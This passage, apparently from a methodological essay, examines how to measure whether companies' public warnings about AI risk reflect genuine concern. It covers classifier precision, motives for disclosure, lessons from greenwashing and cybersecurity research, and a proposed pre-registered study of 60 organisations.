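This could distort a trend, because companies now write more about AI. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that American 10-Ks that mentioned AI averaged about five sentences on it for 2020 and nine for 2024. In practice, a model's mistakes tend to cluster in the same reports, so the effect is probably smaller than in the example. But a model whose accuracy per passage stays the same could still produce more false alarms per report each year.

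The next table shows how different errors would affect the British trend, with recall fixed at 0.97 and the simple correction applied to whole reports.

| Assumption | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.8% | 41.2% | 15-fold |
| Precision of 0.82 in both years | 2.4% | 34.8% | 15-fold |
| Precision of 0.46 in 2020 and 0.82 in 2025 | 1.3% | 34.8% | 26-fold |
| Precision of 0.82 in 2020 and 0.60 in 2025 | 2.4% | 25.5% | 11-fold |

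If errors in public reporting reduce the earlier and later figures by the same proportion, the growth rate calculated from them is still correct. But if that proportion changes over time, growth can look faster or slower than it was.

Precision depends on how common risk passages are, so it may well have been lower in 2020. Risk passages made up about 21% of the test passages. If they made up only 5% in 2020, a model with the same recall and the same 6% rate of false alarms would have had a precision of about 0.46. The last row shows what would happen if the model misclassified passages more often in newer reports because of their language.

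None of this is enough to remove the trend. The model's precision would have had to fall to about 0.06 by 2025 for the true share to have stayed at 2.4%.

The share of relevant reports that a search finds can also change over time. The search terms that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues published don't include "large language model", so their program could miss companies that adopted the newer vocabulary. The best check would be for people to read a random sample of whole reports from every year, including reports in which the program found nothing.

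### What a warning shows about motive

Even if warnings are counted accurately, a company may have given one because it believes it, as marketing, on legal advice, or in the hope of burdening its rivals with regulation. Critics accused Anthropic of commercial motives in September 2026. The table sets out what we would expect to see if a company had only one of these motives.

| Motive | Timing of warnings | Cost the company accepts | Private conduct |
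|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | After new evidence of danger, even at commercially awkward times | Losses with no obvious commercial return | Internal documents match public statements; safety work continues where outsiders can't see it |
| Marketing | Before product launches, funding rounds and share sales | Only what customers or investors will reward | Safety work stops at what outsiders can check |
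| Legal caution | After lawsuits or new guidance, and in required filings | Little beyond lawyers' fees | Lawyers change the text, but budgets and engineering stay the same |
| Burdening rivals | While legislators are drafting rules or a competitor is catching up | Rules that the company already meets or can easily afford | Lobbyists seek thresholds that catch rivals |

Evidence helps distinguish sincere belief from marketing only if it is more likely under one motive than the other. Suppose an observer thinks the two are equally likely explanations for a company's warnings. To use invented figures, the observer estimates that a company that believed its warnings would delay a profitable release 30% of the time, and one using them as marketing would do so 5% of the time. A delay then raises the odds of belief from 1:1 to 6:1, a probability of about 86%. Another speech about danger leaves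 the probability at 50%, because either company would give it.

The observer should write down those estimates before seeing what the company does. Otherwise it's easy to decide afterwards that a sincere company would have done the same.

Private conduct would often be the most revealing evidence of a company's motives, but outsiders rarely see it. They can instead check whether its public statements change when one possible motive disappears. If Anthropic issued its warnings mainly to attract buyers for its shares, the warnings should become milder now that it has sold the shares. If the company believes the warnings, it should keep repeating them elsewhere. If it issued them out of legal caution, they should remain in its annual reports but become less common in speeches.

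Companies also have mixed motives for disclosing information. Hassani and colleagues describe two theories of why companies publish environmental information. One is that companies that perform well publish details to prove it, and the other is that companies that perform badly publish a lot of vague material to stay socially acceptable. Studies support both theories, and a single company can fit both by being precise about its strengths and vague about its weaknesses.

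### Lessons from climate and cybersecurity

Researchers have spent much longer trying to separate talk from action on climate change than on AI safety. Li and colleagues examined oil companies' words, pledges, actions and investments separately. BP used terms about climate change 22 times in its 2009 annual report and 326 times in its 2020 report, but clean energy made up only a little over 2% of its capital spending between 2010 and late 2018. The share was 1.33% at Shell and less than 0.25% each at Chevron and ExxonMobil.

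Li and colleagues conclude that accusations of greenwashing (making a company look greener than it is) are well founded. In their figures, the two companies whose language changed most, BP and Shell, also invested the most. The companies' language was therefore a roughly correct guide to which of them invested more, but it gave a very misleading impression of how much they invested.

Specific pledges weren't reliable either. Shell promised to invest $1 billion to $2 billion a year in renewables from 2018 to 2020 but published a figure only for 2020, when it spent $0.9 billion. Li and colleagues deducted a point when a company contradicted a goal, for example by saying it would increase fossil fuel production. A similar score for AI companies could deduct a point when a company promised outside testing and then lobbied against a law requiring it.

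Measuring how specific a promise is can still help. *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions* (Leippold, Bingler and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model trained to separate specific climate commitments from vague ones, or "cheap talk", in 14,584 annual reports. In a summary for investors, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues report that commitments increased by nearly 20% between 2010 and 2020, while the ratio of vague to specific commitments rose by almost 80%. Companies with more cheap talk also had more negative news coverage and faster growth in emissions.

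Companies that supported a voluntary disclosure framework became vaguer, while those that investors had singled out for pressure became more specific. Investors may have picked companies that were about to publish detailed plans anyway, so this doesn't prove that the pressure worked. But the vagueness among the framework's supporters is another reason not to treat a growing list of signatories to voluntary AI commitments as evidence of growing concern.

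Cybersecurity research suggests checking companies' warnings against later events. In *The Association between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk*, Wang, Rees and Kannan (2009) used the wording of companies' security risk factors to predict which companies would later report a breach. They point out that a disclosure can reflect good or bad news inside the company. A company that writes at length about hackers may have strong defences or may know that its defences are weak, and the amount of text doesn't show which.

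Researchers could test AI companies' warnings about misbehaving agents in this way, because incidents already happen, but they can't do the same for warnings about extinction. Even for lesser harms, they would need to interpret the outcome carefully. Chortareas and colleagues note that a company's emissions can fall because it sold a business, even if it made no effort to reduce pollution. Similarly, an AI company's reported incidents could fall because it released fewer models or stopped looking for problems.

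It also matters whether a company raised a subject itself, because an increase in executives' answers about AI safety may just mean that analysts have started asking. Chortareas and colleagues separated managers' prepared remarks on investor calls from their answers to questions. Companies that talked more about climate in prepared remarks had slightly more recorded greenwashing incidents the next year, but there was no such link for answers. The researchers couldn't check the original transcripts, so this finding is only suggestive.

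Finally, new rules can suddenly increase disclosure. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite research showing that companies under-reported climate risks until regulators intervened. In 2023 the SEC began requiring companies to describe how they manage cybersecurity risks. If it introduces a similar rule for AI, researchers will need to compare companies that the rule covers with similar ones that it doesn't, to avoid mistaking compliance for greater concern.

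### A better study

A study that avoided most of these problems would settle its sample, definitions and predictions before anyone collected the evidence. It could work as follows:

1. Choose 60 organisations by their size at the start of 2022, before ChatGPT: 20 AI companies, 20 venture capital funds and 20 large fund managers. Follow them for several years and report newcomers separately, so that they can't create a trend in the main sample.
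2. Collect the same kinds of material from each one every year, and record gaps as missing.
3. Remove names, dates and product names from the passages, then have two people code each passage independently. They should note any passage whose author they recognise, since removing names won't always hide it.
4. Have people check a random sample of whole documents from every year, to see whether the error rate is changing.
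5. Publish the predictions and the main statistical tests in advance.

Coders would record attention and agreement separately, as in these invented statements.

| Statement | Attention to loss of control? | Agreement with the concern |
|---|---|---|
| "AI could escape our control, so we support compulsory testing" | Yes | Supports |
| "Fear of runaway AI is a myth that helps big companies" | Yes | Opposes |
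| "Our board discussed the debate about runaway AI" | Yes | Neither |
| "We test our hiring software for bias" | No | Not applicable |

A fixed sample of 60 organisations can reveal a change, even though it is small. Suppose that, between one year and a later one, 12 organisations start mentioning loss of control, three stop and the other 45 stay the same. If starting and stopping were equally likely, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur only about 3.5% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure implies if the organisations copy one another, so the study should also check for borrowed wording.

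The study would then compare several signals with predictions such as these.

| Signal | If concern has grown | If only talk has grown | If only legal caution has grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control as a share of passages about AI | Rises | Rises | Rises mainly in filings |
| New commitments with a deadline or a number | Rise | Stay flat | Stay flat |
| Safety's share of computing power, defined the same way each year | Rises | Stays flat or falls | Stays flat |
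| Investors' support for the same safety proposal in successive years | Rises | Stays flat | Stays flat |

A rise in the first row could reflect more concern or only more talk, so the study should rely more on the other three rows. It should also limit the number of main tests. If nothing has changed, 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. Chortareas and colleagues report a result that had a 4.4% probability of arising by chance when considered alone, but a 75% probability once they allowed for all the related tests.

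Some of the evidence would require help from AI companies and venture capital funds. The companies would have to publish their safety spending using a common definition, and the funds would have to keep records of what they asked founders. They might agree to deposit dated records with an independent archive that kept them sealed for five years. Researchers could then compare what investors said in public with what they had asked in private at the time.
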